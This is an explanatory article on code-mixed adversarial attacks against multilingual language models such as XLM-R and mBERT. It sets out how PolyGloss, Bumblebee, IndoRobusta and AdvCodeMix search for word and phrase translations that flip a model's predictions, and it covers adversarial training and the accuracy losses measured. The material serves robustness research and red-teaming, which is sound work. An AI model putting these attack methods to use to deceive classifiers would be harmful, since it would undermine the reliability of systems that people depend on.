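# Code-mixed adversarial examples and adversarial training for multilingual robustness

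## What is a code-mixed adversarial example?

A code-mixed adversarial example is a sentence in which a program has replaced some words or phrases with their translations into other languages. The program chooses replacements to make a language model change its answer, although the sentence's meaning is supposed to stay the same. Researchers use these examples to test multilingual models, and some also add code-mixed sentences to the training data to try to make the models more robust. In *Code-Mixing on Sesame Street*, Tan and Joty (2021) presented what they believed to be the first attacks of this kind.

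One of Tan and Joty's examples comes from natural language inference, a task in which a model predicts whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. In the premise, somebody recalls a time when two or three aircraft would arrive in a week. The hypothesis is "There are never any aircraft arriving." The multilingual model XLM-R correctly predicted "contradiction". Their program then replaced the first few words of the premise ("Well it got to where") with a Russian phrase and a Swahili word, and the start of the hypothesis with the Chinese 从来没有, roughly "there have never been". The rest stayed in English, including both mentions of aircraft. Somebody who knows all four languages would still see a contradiction, but XLM-R now predicted "entailment".

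### Mixing languages within a sentence

Code-mixing means using words or phrases from two or more languages in one sentence. Multilingual people often do it in conversation, on social media and in text messages. Tan and Joty reprint real examples from a study of Facebook posts, including one about party workers who will "come with me without *virodh*", where *virodh* is Hindi for protest. English is the matrix language of that sentence because it supplies the grammar, and Hindi, which supplies the inserted word, is the embedded language. The roles are reversed in "Befitting reply to mere papa ne maaraa" (my father gave a befitting reply), where the grammar is Hindi. Tan and Joty use English as the matrix language in all their experiments, partly because it has that role in many code-mixing societies and partly because good translation models from English are easy to get.

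Researchers in this field use "code-switching" inconsistently. Tan and Joty reserve it for a change of language between sentences. Birshert and Artemova (2021), in *Call Larisa Ivanovna*, use it for mixing within a sentence. Sheth, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Monolingual Assumptions*, a survey of 327 studies, apply it to any alternation between languages within an utterance or a longer discourse. The attacks all mix languages within a sentence, so "code-mixing" fits them whichever term a paper uses.

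Tan and Joty acknowledge that most people who code-mix are bilingual and use two languages at a time. The aircraft example mixes four, which they call "extreme code-mixing" and defend as a stress test.

### The models and the test sets

Most of the direct evidence on these attacks dates from 2021 and 2022 and concerns multilingual encoders, which are neural networks that turn text into lists of numbers that a small added layer can use to predict a label. An encoder is first pre-trained to fill in words that have been hidden in ordinary text. Multilingual BERT, or mBERT, was pre-trained this way on the Wikipedias of 104 languages. Pires, Schlinger and Garrette (2019), in *How multilingual is Multilingual BERT?*, point out that the procedure doesn't mark which language a text is in or explicitly push a sentence and its translation towards similar numbers.

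Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) at Facebook's AI laboratory introduced XLM-R in *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale*. They trained it on more than two terabytes of web text in 100 languages, in a base version with 270 million parameters and a large one with 550 million. (Llama 3.1 8B, which is fairly small for a large language model, has 8 billion.) They left out the language markers that an earlier model, XLM, had attached to its input, partly because they expected XLM-R to handle code-switching better without them. Both encoders were pre-trained on monolingual text.

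These models became popular because of cross-lingual transfer, in which engineers fine-tune the encoder on labelled examples in one language, usually English, and then use it in others. Pires and colleagues fine-tuned mBERT to tag parts of speech in Urdu, which uses the Arabic script. It then tagged 91% of Hindi words correctly, although it had never seen a tagged word in Devanagari, the script used for Hindi. From English to Japanese, accuracy was only 49%, and they suggest that the different word order may explain this.

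XNLI, one of two test sets for cross-lingual transfer that recur in work on code-mixed attacks, covers natural language inference. In *XNLI*, Conneau, Lample and colleagues (2018) collected 7,500 English pairs of premise and hypothesis, had professional translators put them into fourteen other languages, and copied the English labels across. Copying the labels is only safe if translation preserves the relation between the two sentences. To check this, they asked two bilingual annotators to label fresh samples in English and French. The annotators recovered the agreed English label 85% of the time in English and 83% in French, so translation seems to have had little effect on the labels. There were exceptions, such as a Chinese pair in which "upright" had become "sitting upright", which turned an entailment about somebody standing into a contradiction.

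XQuAD tests question answering by having a model mark the part of a paragraph that answers a question. Artetxe, Ruder and Yogatama (2019) built it for *On the Cross-lingual Transferability of Monolingual Representations* by having 240 paragraphs and 1,190 questions from the English dataset SQuAD professionally translated into ten languages. mBERT's F1 score, which measures the average overlap between the marked text and the correct answer, was 88.9 in English and 42.7 in Thai.

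Both sets are still in use. *Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer using Prefix-Based Adaptation* (2025) reports on both, with Romanian now among the XQuAD languages, and *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2025) uses XQuAD with Llama 3.1.

In standard multilingual benchmarks, each example is in a single language, so a model can do well on all fifteen languages of XNLI without seeing a mixed sentence. The XNLI paper notes that its parallel translations would allow pairings such as an Arabic premise with a French hypothesis, with more than 1.5 million combinations in all, but it doesn't pursue that use. The translations also make the data convenient for an attacker, who can take phrases from fourteen professional translations of every English sentence.

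### The definition in symbols

Christian Szegedy and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial example" in image recognition. Their paper, *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), showed that a change too small to see could make a network give a different answer. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy described such changes as "intentionally worst-case perturbations" and trained a network on the changed inputs. The definition for images has hardly changed since. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still defines an adversarial example as an input that is a very small numerical distance from a real one and produces a wrong output.

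That does not carry over directly to text. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (Zhang, Sheng and colleagues, 2019) explains that text is discrete, that readers notice a changed word at once, and that one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence. An attack on text therefore needs a different rule for which changes count as harmless. In code-mixed attacks, the rule is that a phrase may be replaced by its translation.

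Let *x* be the original input and *y* its correct label. Let *S*(*x*) be the set of all inputs that the rule allows an attacker to build from *x*, including *x* itself. The symbol *θ* stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and *L*(*θ*, *x*, *y*) for the loss, which for these classifiers grows as the model assigns less probability to the correct label. The adversarial example is then

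$$x_{\mathrm{adv}} = \underset{x' \in S(x)}{\arg\max}\; L(\theta, x', y)$$

Here *x′* ranges over the permitted inputs, and "arg max" selects the one with the highest loss. The attack succeeds if the model answers that input incorrectly. On some examples, the model answers even the highest-loss input correctly.

The formula keeps the original label *y* for every member of *S*(*x*), but errors in automatic translation can make that label wrong. In another of Tan and Joty's examples, the premise mentions a girl who can help, and the hypothesis is "There is no one who can help me." The Arabic word that replaces "There is no" means, as printed, "there is". XLM-R's prediction changed from "contradiction" to "entailment", which Tan and Joty present as a successful attack, but "entailment" appears to be the right answer for the altered sentence.

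The set is also far too large to search completely. A sentence of ten phrases, each of which can stay in English or appear in any of fourteen other languages, has 15 to the power of 10 versions, or about 577 billion. Real attacks build the mixed sentence step by step and keep the changes that raise the loss, so they find a damaging version but not necessarily the worst one. Robust accuracy, the share of test examples that a model still gets right after such a search, is therefore optimistic, because a better search could only lower it.

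Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training objective. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it the form that most later work refers to. For sentences it reads

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\,\max_{x' \in S(x)} L(\theta, x', y)\right]$$

𝒟 is the distribution from which labelled examples come, and 𝔼 is the expected value over that distribution, in practice an average over the training set. The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the permitted input with the highest loss for each example. The outer minimum is the training, which chooses the parameters *θ* that make the average of these highest losses as small as possible. Mądry and colleagues worked with images, so they wrote the altered input as *x* + *δ*, where *δ* is a small change to the pixels. The formula here uses a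 set of whole sentences instead, because a number can't be added to a sentence.

The formula is attractive because a small loss on the worst member of *S*(*x*) guarantees a small loss on every member. The guarantee does not extend to examples outside the set. A set built from the fifteen XNLI languages, for instance, contains no Indonesian phrases. *Optimization Problems for Machine Learning* (2019) makes the related point that adding adversarial examples to the training data does not guarantee protection against new kinds of attack. A full search on every training example also takes a lot of computation. Tan and Joty's method, code-mixed adversarial training (CAT), instead samples translated phrases at random, so it follows the min-max formula only loosely.

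### What the attacker can see

Attacks also differ in how much access the attacker has to the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has access to the model's inner workings, including its parameters. In a black-box attack, as Zhang and colleagues define it, the attacker has no access to the parameters, the loss function or the training data, and can at most submit inputs and see the outputs. This difference affects the measured accuracy. Mądry and colleagues' network for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, kept 46% accuracy against their strongest white-box attack and more than 64% against weaker black-box attacks.

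Grey-box attacks lie in between, and definitions differ here too. *Adversarial Machine Learning in Text Analysis and Generation* (2021) defines them as attacks with partial knowledge, such as the type of training data. Birshert and Artemova use the term for attacks with access to the predicted probabilities and the loss, and they call their own code-mixed attacks grey-box. Tan and Joty call theirs black-box, although their program also computes the loss of each candidate sentence to decide which to keep. Both attacks need much the same information, and "grey-box" seems the more accurate word for them, since neither program would get what it needs from an online service that returns an answer without probabilities. Earlier work also used "black-box" loosely. *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (2018) describes black-box attacks on text that do not need the model's parameters but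 still require its prediction scores.

### Two meanings of robustness

When a paper reports that a model has become more robust to code-mixing, this may mean either of two things. One is worst-case accuracy within a perturbation family, the family being the set of changes that an attack may make. The other is average accuracy on natural multilingual text, the kind that people write for their own purposes. If *f*(*x*) is the model's answer to *x*, and **1**[…] equals one when the statement in the brackets is true and zero when it is false, the two quantities are

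$$A_{\text{worst}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\min_{x' \in S(x)} \mathbf{1}[f(x')=y]\right], \qquad A_{\text{natural}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{Q}}\big[\mathbf{1}[f(x)=y]\big]$$

where 𝒬 is the distribution of what multilingual people actually write. Adversarial training aims at the first. A company whose users write half in Hindi and half in English cares mostly about the second, unless some of those users are trying to trick the model.

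Tan and Joty suggest that a model's accuracy on well-made adversarial examples could be a lower bound on its accuracy on the text those examples imitate, and that a model which withstands mixed sentences from some set of languages can reasonably be expected to do better on real mixing in those languages. The first suggestion would follow if every natural mixed sentence were a member of *S*(*x*) for some test example *x*, and if the proportions of topics and labels were the same, because a model does at least as well on any member of a set as on the worst one. Even then, raising the lower bound need not raise average accuracy on natural text. A model's worst-case accuracy could rise from 5% to 50% while its accuracy on natural text stayed at 70%.

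Natural code-mixed sentences often fall outside the set. Script is the clearest example. Hindi speakers who mix in English often write the Hindi in Latin letters, whereas Tan and Joty's attacks generally keep each language in its own script. Pires and colleagues measured how this affects mBERT on real Hindi-English text. After fine-tuning on separate Hindi and English sentences, the model tagged 86.6% of words correctly when annotators had restored the Hindi to Devanagari, but only 50.4% when the Hindi was in Latin letters. Fine-tuning on real mixed text in Latin letters raised accuracy on such text to 85.6%. The spelling therefore did much more harm than the mixing itself in this test, and a model could become very good at resisting phrase substitutions without learning anything about Hindi in Latin letters.

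Only experiments can therefore show whether training for worst-case accuracy also makes a model accurate on natural text, and the early papers did not settle the question. Tan and Joty concede that their methods do not fully model real code-mixing. Birshert and Artemova, who worked on assistants that handle requests such as flight bookings, thought their training on mixed sentences would most likely help with real ones, but they had no natural code-mixed requests to test it on and called the benefit "only a hypothesis".

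## How does an attack choose which words to switch?

A code-mixed attack needs candidate translations for each word or phrase and a way to choose among them. Tan and Joty wrote two such attacks, PolyGloss, which replaces single words, and Bumblebee, which replaces phrases. They get their translations in different ways but use the same search procedure. Both can draw on many languages at once, but Salesforce AI Research points out in a blog post about the work that an attack allowed to use fifteen languages may not use all fifteen in a sentence.

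### PolyGloss

PolyGloss looks up each English word in bilingual dictionaries. Many words have several meanings, so a dictionary alone would supply a lot of wrong translations. For "spring" in the invented sentence "The spring in the mattress broke", a French dictionary may offer *printemps* (the season), *source* (where water comes out of the ground) and *ressort* (a metal coil). PolyGloss keeps only the words that also occur in a translation of the whole sentence. Here that translation could be "Le ressort du matelas a cassé", so PolyGloss would keep only *ressort*.

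The filter works because a single sentence rarely contains the same word in two senses. It needs only a translation, whereas the usual alternative, a program that labels every word with its sense, needs an annotated inventory of senses for each language. XNLI supplies translations for its languages, and Tan and Joty used machine translation for eighteen others, including Afrikaans and Ukrainian.

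After filtering, about one candidate per language remains for each word, and none remains where the dictionary has no entry. The PolyGloss tests omit Swahili and Urdu because suitable dictionaries were lacking. The filter keeps a dictionary's word only if it appears in the translation, so it probably also discards some correct words, since a translator may have picked a synonym or the grammar may have required a different ending.

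PolyGloss produced the sentence "He vardı yedi hermanas and no brothers in his family." *Hermanas* is Spanish for "sisters", and *vardı* and *yedi* are Turkish for "there were" and "seven". Each word is a reasonable translation on its own, but Turkish normally puts *vardı* at the end of the clause, after the thing that somebody has. PolyGloss ignores word order.

### Bumblebee

Bumblebee works out which words of the English sentence correspond to which words of each translation, a step known as alignment. It then takes matching phrases from the translations, so it doesn't need a dictionary.

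Tan and Joty aligned the words with a program that compares the numbers XLM-R assigns to the words of the two sentences. XLM-R is also one of the models they attacked. Of the program's several settings, they recommend a cautious one called "Match" over "Itermax", which gave more candidates but noisier ones. The aligner still made mistakes, such as often pairing "the" with the Chinese 的, which marks possession. It did better on English and French than on English and Chinese, whose word orders differ more.

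The next step, phrase extraction, comes from an older style of machine translation that translated by looking up phrases. An English phrase and a foreign phrase form a pair if no word in either one is linked to a word outside the other. In "does not work" and its French translation, "ne fonctionne pas", "not" is linked to both *ne* and *pas*, and "work" is linked to *fonctionne*. The program can replace "work" by itself, but it can't replace "not" by itself, because the stretch from *ne* to *pas* also contains *fonctionne*. It can instead swap all of "does not work" for "ne fonctionne pas".

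This gives Bumblebee more candidates than PolyGloss, since any word the aligner can link may be replaceable, even if no dictionary lists it. Tan and Joty recommend PolyGloss when preserving the meaning of individual words matters most, and Bumblebee when the aim is to switch phrases or when no dictionary exists. Bumblebee needs translations, which are hard to get for some languages, so Tan and Joty also tested it with an English-French translation model trained without paired sentences. The attack was about as damaging as with ordinary translations.

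### The equivalence constraint

Bumblebee also has a rule about word order. It goes back to the linguist Shana Poplack's equivalence constraint, which proposes that people switch languages only where the switch breaks the grammar of neither language. Winata, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Code-Switched Language Models Using Neural Based Synthetic Data from Parallel Sentences*, turned this constraint into a test that a program can run. They were generating English-Chinese text to train language models, and they thought a full grammatical analysis would make too many errors on such different languages, so they checked only the order of the aligned words.

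Let *a*ᵢ be the position of a word in one sentence and *b*ᵢ the position of its counterpart in the translation. Two aligned pairs *i* and *j* cross if

$$(a_i-a_j)(b_i-b_j)<0$$

Two words sometimes come in opposite orders in the two languages. English has "is actually", for example, while Chinese puts 其实 (actually) before 是 (is). Winata and colleagues forbid a switch at such a point.

Tan and Joty use a narrower version. Bumblebee rejects a replacement only if it comes from the same language as the word before it and would also disrupt the syntax of the phrase. The rule would probably have blocked *yedi* after *vardı* in the sentence about the seven sisters, but it allows a Spanish word after a Turkish one regardless of the word order in either language. The rule weakens the attack by removing candidates. When Tan and Joty turned it off, Bumblebee did more damage to all four models they tested.

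### Beam search and its cost

Both attacks go through a sentence from beginning to end. At each position, the program tries the candidates, runs the model on each resulting sentence and records the loss. It keeps the sentence or sentences with the highest loss and moves to the next position. This is beam search, and the kept sentences are the beam. TextAttack, a software library for attacks on language models, includes a version that keeps eight sentences by default and stops once one of them fools the model. Tan and Joty kept only one sentence in their main experiments, which makes the search greedy, meaning that it takes the best option at each step and never goes back.

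The search continues after it finds a sentence that fools the model. The program saves the sentences that succeed and returns two of them, one with the lowest loss and one with the highest. According to *Adversarial Polyglots* (2021), Tan and Joty's guide to their code, the lowest-loss sentence usually contains fewer changes, while the highest-loss sentence should work better against other models. This makes the highest-loss sentence more useful for building fixed adversaries, which researchers create with one model and reuse to test others.

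Running the model takes most of the effort in a search like this, so it is natural to measure cost by the number of times the program queries the model. Tan and Joty give it as

$$O(|B|\,|C|\,|\mathbb{L}|\,|S|)$$

where |*B*| is the number of sentences in the beam, |*C*| the number of candidates, |𝕃| the number of embedded languages and |*S*| the length of the sentence. The *O* means that the number of queries grows at most in proportion to the product. If |*C*| counts the candidates for one position in one language, the formula is easy to apply. A sentence of ten phrases, with fourteen embedded languages, one candidate per language and a beam of one, needs about 140 queries, whereas a full search would have to try all 577 billion versions. The search is cheap because it adds up the options at each position instead of multiplying them.

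Adding languages made Bumblebee more successful than widening its beam did, even though doubling either one adds the same amount to the bound on computation. Tan and Joty measured the attack's success rate relative to the model's accuracy on unaltered text. With Swahili as the only embedded language and a beam of one, the rate was 48.5%. Widening the beam to three raised it to 49.7%. Keeping the beam at one and adding French raised it to 69.1%, and adding Spanish as well raised it to 75.7%. Another language adds new candidate words, while a wider beam only explores more combinations of the same few words. The search also matters, since random choices from Bumblebee's candidates did far less harm.

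On eight graphics processors, Bumblebee took only 60 to 90 minutes to attack the 5,010 test examples of XNLI with all fifteen languages, and less than ten minutes with one embedded language. PolyGloss, which has no alignment step, took under half an hour even with 31 languages.

### A worked example

Suppose that a model labels reviews as positive or negative, and that somebody has written "My new phone died yesterday." The correct label is "negative". The attacker may use Spanish and Indonesian, and has these translations:

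- Spanish: Mi teléfono nuevo murió ayer.
- Indonesian: Ponsel baru saya mati kemarin.

The table follows Bumblebee with a beam of one. The losses are invented, each phrase is a single word, and the program may always leave a word in English. It checks for crossing alignments to test whether a switch disrupts the syntax. The loss is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gives to "negative". The original sentence has a loss of 0.20, and the model's answer becomes wrong when the loss rises above 0.69, which is when *p* falls below one half.

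| English word | Spanish option | Indonesian option | Kept | Loss afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| My | mi: 0.22 | saya: 0.31 | saya | 0.31 |
| new | nuevo: 0.35 | baru: blocked | nuevo | 0.35 |
| phone | teléfono: blocked | ponsel: 0.33 | phone | 0.35 |
| died | murió: 0.58 | mati: 0.81 | mati | 0.81 |
| yesterday | ayer: 0.86 | kemarin: 0.84 | ayer | 0.86 |

At the first word, *saya* gives the highest loss, so the program keeps it. The equivalence constraint then blocks *baru*, because it would follow *saya*, and the two come in the opposite order in the Indonesian translation. This is sensible here, because "saya baru" is a real Indonesian phrase that means roughly "I have just". The program takes *nuevo* instead. The constraint also blocks *teléfono*, which comes before *nuevo* in Spanish. *Ponsel* passes the constraint but lowers the loss from 0.35 to 0.33, so the program leaves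 "phone" in English.

The model's answer flips at the fourth word, where *mati* raises the loss to 0.81, which corresponds to a probability of about 44% for "negative". *Ayer* raises the loss slightly more, to 0.86, giving the final sentence "saya nuevo phone mati ayer", with four switches. The program would also return "saya nuevo phone mati yesterday", which has three switches and the lowest loss of the successful versions.

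The search took nine queries: one for the original sentence and eight for the candidates that the constraint allowed. Without the constraint, there are 3^5 = 243 versions of the sentence, and the greedy search could easily have missed a better one. For example, if "mi baru phone died yesterday" had a loss of 0.40, the search would never have tried it, because it had already discarded *mi*. With a beam of two, it would have kept both *saya* and *mi* after the first word and found this version at the second.

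### Attacks on a flight-booking assistant

Birshert and Artemova use a simpler search to attack a different sort of model, one that processes requests to a travel assistant. Their models are built on mBERT and XLM-R. For each request, a model predicts the intent, such as finding a flight, and fills in slots, such as the departure city and the date. The requests come from MultiATIS++, which has parallel versions in seven languages, with 893 test requests in each. Each attack switches words into only one other language.

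The attack visits the words in random order, replaces each one with its translation, and keeps the replacement if the loss doesn't fall. A sentence may therefore contain switches that left the loss unchanged and did nothing to fool the model, although Birshert and Artemova describe the attack as keeping changes that increase the loss. The search has no beam and no constraint on word order. With one translation per word, it needs one query per word, plus one for the original request.

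In one possible run on the invented phone review, with Indonesian as the embedded language, the program first switches "died" to *mati*, which raises the loss from 0.20 to 0.66. *Saya* raises it to 0.70, which is enough to make the model wrong. *Kemarin* leaves it at 0.70, and the program keeps the switch. *Ponsel* would lower it to 0.68, so the program keeps "phone". Finally, *baru* raises the loss to 0.74. The result, "saya baru phone mati kemarin", contains the pair of words that Bumblebee's constraint ruled out. Another random order could have produced a different sentence. Bumblebee's fixed order avoids that variation, but it always settles the words at the beginning before those at the end.

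Birshert and Artemova take translations from two sources. In the word-level attack, Facebook's translation model M2M-100 translates each word on its own. One result is "what sind die flights from las vegas to ontario", in which the German "sind die" replaces "are the". This attack has no filter like the one in PolyGloss, so it may translate a word with several meanings in the wrong sense.

In the phrase-level attack, an aligner based on mBERT matches each word to its counterpart in a parallel translation. The name is a little misleading, because the attack still goes through the English words one at a time. Birshert and Artemova give the example of a request that began "please find flights available" and became "encontre find flights disponíveis from kansas city para newark". The alignment seems to have gone wrong here, because *encontre* is Portuguese for "find" but has replaced "please".

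Their word-level attack did more damage than their phrase-level one. Tan and Joty similarly found that PolyGloss without its filter did more damage than Bumblebee. Wrong translations may partly explain both results, although Tan and Joty think the larger number of candidates matters more in their case.

XNLI has one label for each pair of sentences, but slot labels are attached to individual words, so a switch that changes the number of words also requires a change to the labels. In the BIO labelling scheme, B marks the first word of a slot, I marks any further word of it, and O marks a word outside every slot. If the English "nonstop" fills a slot and the program replaces it with the Portuguese *sem escalas*, the program must label *sem* B and *escalas* I. Otherwise, every label after that point would belong to the wrong word, and the loss would rise even if the model made no mistakes. Tan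 and Joty avoid a related difficulty in question answering by changing only the question, which leaves the paragraph and the answer in it intact.

### IndoRobusta

Another approach is to decide which words matter before translating anything. *IndoRobusta* (Adilazuarda, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2022) does this to attack sentiment and emotion classifiers for Indonesian text, with English, Javanese, Sundanese or Malay as the embedded language. The program skips any text the model already misclassifies. For the rest, it masks each word in turn and measures how much the model relied on it.

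Let *p*(*y* | *x*) be the probability that the model gives to the correct label *y*, and let *x*∖*w* be the sentence with the word *w* masked. If the model still answers correctly, the importance of the word is

$$I_w = p(y\mid x)-p(y\mid x_{\setminus w})$$

If the model now prefers a wrong label *ȳ*, the rise in the probability of that label counts as well:

$$I_w = \big[p(y\mid x)-p(y\mid x_{\setminus w})\big]+\big[p(\bar y\mid x_{\setminus w})-p(\bar y\mid x)\big]$$

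For example, if masking a word lowers the probability of the correct label from 0.90 to 0.30 and raises that of a wrong one from 0.05 to 0.60, the word's importance is 0.60 + 0.55 = 1.15. Adilazuarda and colleagues reverse the two terms in the last bracket, probably by mistake. With the terms in that order, the two brackets would cancel if *ȳ* stood for all the wrong labels together, and a word that decided the model's answer would score zero.

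The program selects the most important words, which make up 40% of the sentence in the main experiment and between 20% and 80% in others. Google Translate translates them one by one, and the program replaces them all at once. It then calculates a similarity score between the new sentence and the original. If the score is below a set threshold, the program resamples the words and tries again.

The attack picks words whose removal hurts the model's predictions, on the assumption that translating them will hurt its predictions too. It doesn't use the model's loss on the translated sentence, so the ranking takes only one query per word, however many languages the attacker wants to try. But a model's accuracy after this attack is a less reliable estimate of its worst-case accuracy than its accuracy after a search over the translations themselves, and the two figures aren't comparable.

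Adilazuarda and colleagues also list the words that the program picked most consistently. In the sentiment data, many of them express the sentiment directly, such as *nyaman* (comfortable), *kecewa* (disappointed) and *mengecewakan* (disappointing). The ranking should favor such words, but mistranslating them puts the sentence's label most at risk. *Keren* ("cool" as in impressive) became *sejuk* in Malay and *tiis* in Sundanese, which both refer to temperature. The abbreviation *hrs*, which in Indonesian messages usually stands for *harus* (must), became *jam* in Javanese and Malay, as if it were the English abbreviation for hours. Checking each word against a translation of the whole sentence, as PolyGloss does, might have caught both errors.

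Some switches leave the word unchanged. *Murah* (cheap) is the same word in Indonesian, Javanese, Malay and Sundanese. The word that the program chose most consistently in the emotion data was "love", which the Indonesian writers had already borrowed from English, so translating it into English has no effect.

### AdvCodeMix attacks text that is already mixed

*AdvCodeMix* (Das, Basak and colleagues, 2022) ranks words in much the same way, but for a different purpose. It starts from Hindi-English and Bengali-English texts that are already code-mixed, and attacks models that classify their sentiment. It ranks the words by replacing each with an "unknown" marker, then works through the top two, four or eight. Eight words is more than half of an average sentence, which has 12 words in the Hindi-English dataset and 15 in the Bengali-English one.

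For each word, the program tries three changes in a fixed order. It first replaces a group of letters with another that sounds similar, so that the Bengali *bhalo* (good) becomes *valo*. Then it repeats a letter, so that the Hindi *mafi* (pardon) becomes *mafii*. Finally, it translates the word into the other language of the pair, so that the Hindi *bacha* becomes "baby". The program stops as soon as a change flips the model's answer. If none does, it keeps the change that most lowered the probability of the correct label and goes on to the next word.

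Two of the three changes therefore concern spelling, and the program tries them first. A successful attack may show only that the model can't handle *valo* for *bhalo*, which is a real problem with social media text but a different one from mixing languages. The translations can also remove code-mixing, whereas those of PolyGloss and Bumblebee add it. If *bacha* is the only Hindi word in an English sentence, replacing it with "baby" leaves the sentence entirely in English.

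## How much accuracy do models lose, and why?

In 2021, Tan and Joty attacked four multilingual encoders that they had fine-tuned only on English examples, and all four gave very few correct answers on XNLI. The table gives accuracy in percent when Bumblebee could use all fifteen XNLI languages with a beam of one. The random column gives the average over five runs in which candidate phrases were picked at random, without using the loss. Unicoder is an encoder of the same size as XLM-R base.

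| Model | Unaltered text | Random mixing | Bumblebee |
|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-R large | 79.85 | 75.04 | 8.18 |
| XLM-R base | 74.06 | 65.19 | 3.53 |
| mBERT | 65.66 | 59.17 | 4.45 |
| Unicoder | 73.69 | 65.55 | 3.61 |

XNLI has three equally common labels, so random guessing would score about 33%. The attack can push a model's accuracy far below that because an example counts as wrong if the model misclassifies any version of it that the attack tries.

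Tan and Joty also describe the result for XLM-R large as a "success rate of 89.75%". This is the fall in accuracy, 71.67 points, as a share of the original accuracy of 79.85%. The model's error rate on the attacked examples was slightly higher, at 91.82%, because it also counts examples the model got wrong before the attack.

The figures for unaltered text are averages over all fifteen languages, but the attacked sentences all start out in English, which these models handle best. *Translation Artifacts in Cross-lingual Transfer Learning* (Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre, 2020) reports that XLM-R large has an accuracy of 88.8% on the English test set and 80.1% across languages. Measured from the English figure, random mixing lowers the model's accuracy by about 14 points instead of 5. Mixing alone therefore causes a larger loss than the table shows, although the search still causes most of it.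 Newer models also lose some accuracy without any search. In *Lost in the Mix* (2025), translating nouns in English test questions lowered the accuracy of a Llama model with 3 billion parameters from 54% to between 47% and 50%, depending on the language.

### Losses on other tasks

In Tan and Joty's test on XQuAD, where Bumblebee changed only the question, the F1 score of XLM-R large fell from 75.64 to 35.32, and the share of its answers that exactly matched the correct one fell from 61.39% to 22.52%. The F1 score of XLM-R base fell from 68.90 to 17.95, and that of mBERT from 64.66 to 20.66. These losses are smaller than those on XNLI, possibly because most of the input on XQuAD stayed intact and F1 gives partial credit for answers that are too long or too short.

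Birshert and Artemova measured how often a model correctly identified both the intent and every slot in a flight request. They trained some models on all seven languages of MultiATIS++ and others only on English.

| Training data | No attack | Phrase-level attack | Word-level attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven languages | 83% | 35% | 14% |
| English only | 60% | 10% | 5% |

Most of the errors were in the slots. Under the word-level attack, the models trained on all seven languages recognised 88% of intents, down from 98%, while their F1 score for slots fell from 0.95 to 0.6. These slot errors lower accuracy sharply because a request counts as correct only if every slot is right. For example, a model that gets each of five slots right 80% of the time, independently of the others, gets all five right only 33% of the time.

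The results for the models trained on all seven languages are more surprising. These models had learned the task in every language the attack used, and without an attack they parsed an average of 79% of requests entirely correctly across the seven languages. Yet they could handle a request in English or in German and still fail on one that combined the two.

Losses on Indonesian text were much smaller. In 2022, Adilazuarda and colleagues translated the 40% of words that mattered most to each model's prediction. Averaged over five models, accuracy on emotion classification fell by 10.91 points with English as the embedded language, 11.09 with Sundanese, 11.61 with Malay and 13.09 with Javanese. On sentiment classification, it fell by 2.31, 2.81, 3.40 and 3.84 points, in the same order. Translating more than 40% of the words lowered accuracy only slightly further. This attack is weaker than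 Bumblebee, so the smaller losses don't show that the models were more robust.

Two of the five models were versions of IndoBERT, which was pre-trained only for Indonesian. They lost about 10 points on emotion classification, while mBERT and the two sizes of XLM-R lost between 12 and 13. The pre-training data for these three multilingual models included Indonesian and all four embedded languages, so training on the languages separately did not protect them here either. On sentiment classification, neither group had a clear advantage.

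### More translations to choose from

A search can do much more damage than random mixing because it tries many versions of each sentence. If each mixed version has a 2% chance of fooling the model, the chance that at least one of 100 independent versions succeeds is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. Real versions of a sentence share many words, so they aren't independent, but Bumblebee also keeps each harmful switch and builds on it instead of trying versions blindly.

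By the same reasoning, more candidates should make an attack stronger. This fits Bumblebee's results, which improved much more with extra embedded languages than with a wider beam. Extra languages also helped PolyGloss. With its filter on, it reduced XLM-R large's accuracy to 28.28% with thirteen languages available, including English, and to 8.76% with thirty-one.

Without the filter, PolyGloss reduced the same model to 6.06% accuracy with only thirteen languages. The filter removes many candidates, so the unfiltered attack had more to choose from, but it may also have used wrong translations that changed what the sentences meant. Tan and Joty argue that the number of candidates is the likelier reason it did better, since the filtered attack did nearly as much damage once it had enough languages.

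Their test shows that filtered translations can be very damaging in large numbers. It doesn't show how much wrong translations contributed to the unfiltered result, because the two attacks had different numbers of candidates. They also used machine translations for the eighteen extra languages, so more errors may remain.

Bumblebee's rule about word order also limits the candidates. Using thirteen languages, the attack reduced XLM-R large's accuracy to 11.31% with the rule and 5.22% without it, and mBERT's to 6.10% and 1.19%. Among the three smaller models, mBERT did best with the rule and worst without it, and Tan and Joty suggest that mBERT may be more sensitive to disrupted syntax. However, without the rule, the three models were within 0.3 points of each other, a difference of about 14 of the 5,010 test examples.

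### Differences between languages and scripts

Tan and Joty also embedded nineteen languages in English one at a time and attacked XLM-R base with each. The table shows twelve of them, with the amount of text in each language used to pre-train XLM-R.

| Embedded language | Pre-training text (GB) | Accuracy under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Romanian | 61.4 | 56.26 |
| Turkish | 20.9 | 55.76 |
| Russian | 278.0 | 54.33 |
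| Indonesian | 148.3 | 50.91 |
| Afrikaans | 1.3 | 49.30 |
| French | 56.8 | 49.00 |
| Hindi | 20.2 | 48.62 |
| Urdu | 5.7 | 42.09 |
| Albanian | 5.4 | 40.13 |
| Swahili | 1.6 | 38.54 |
| Filipino | 3.1 | 36.96 |
| Vietnamese | 137.3 | 36.32 |

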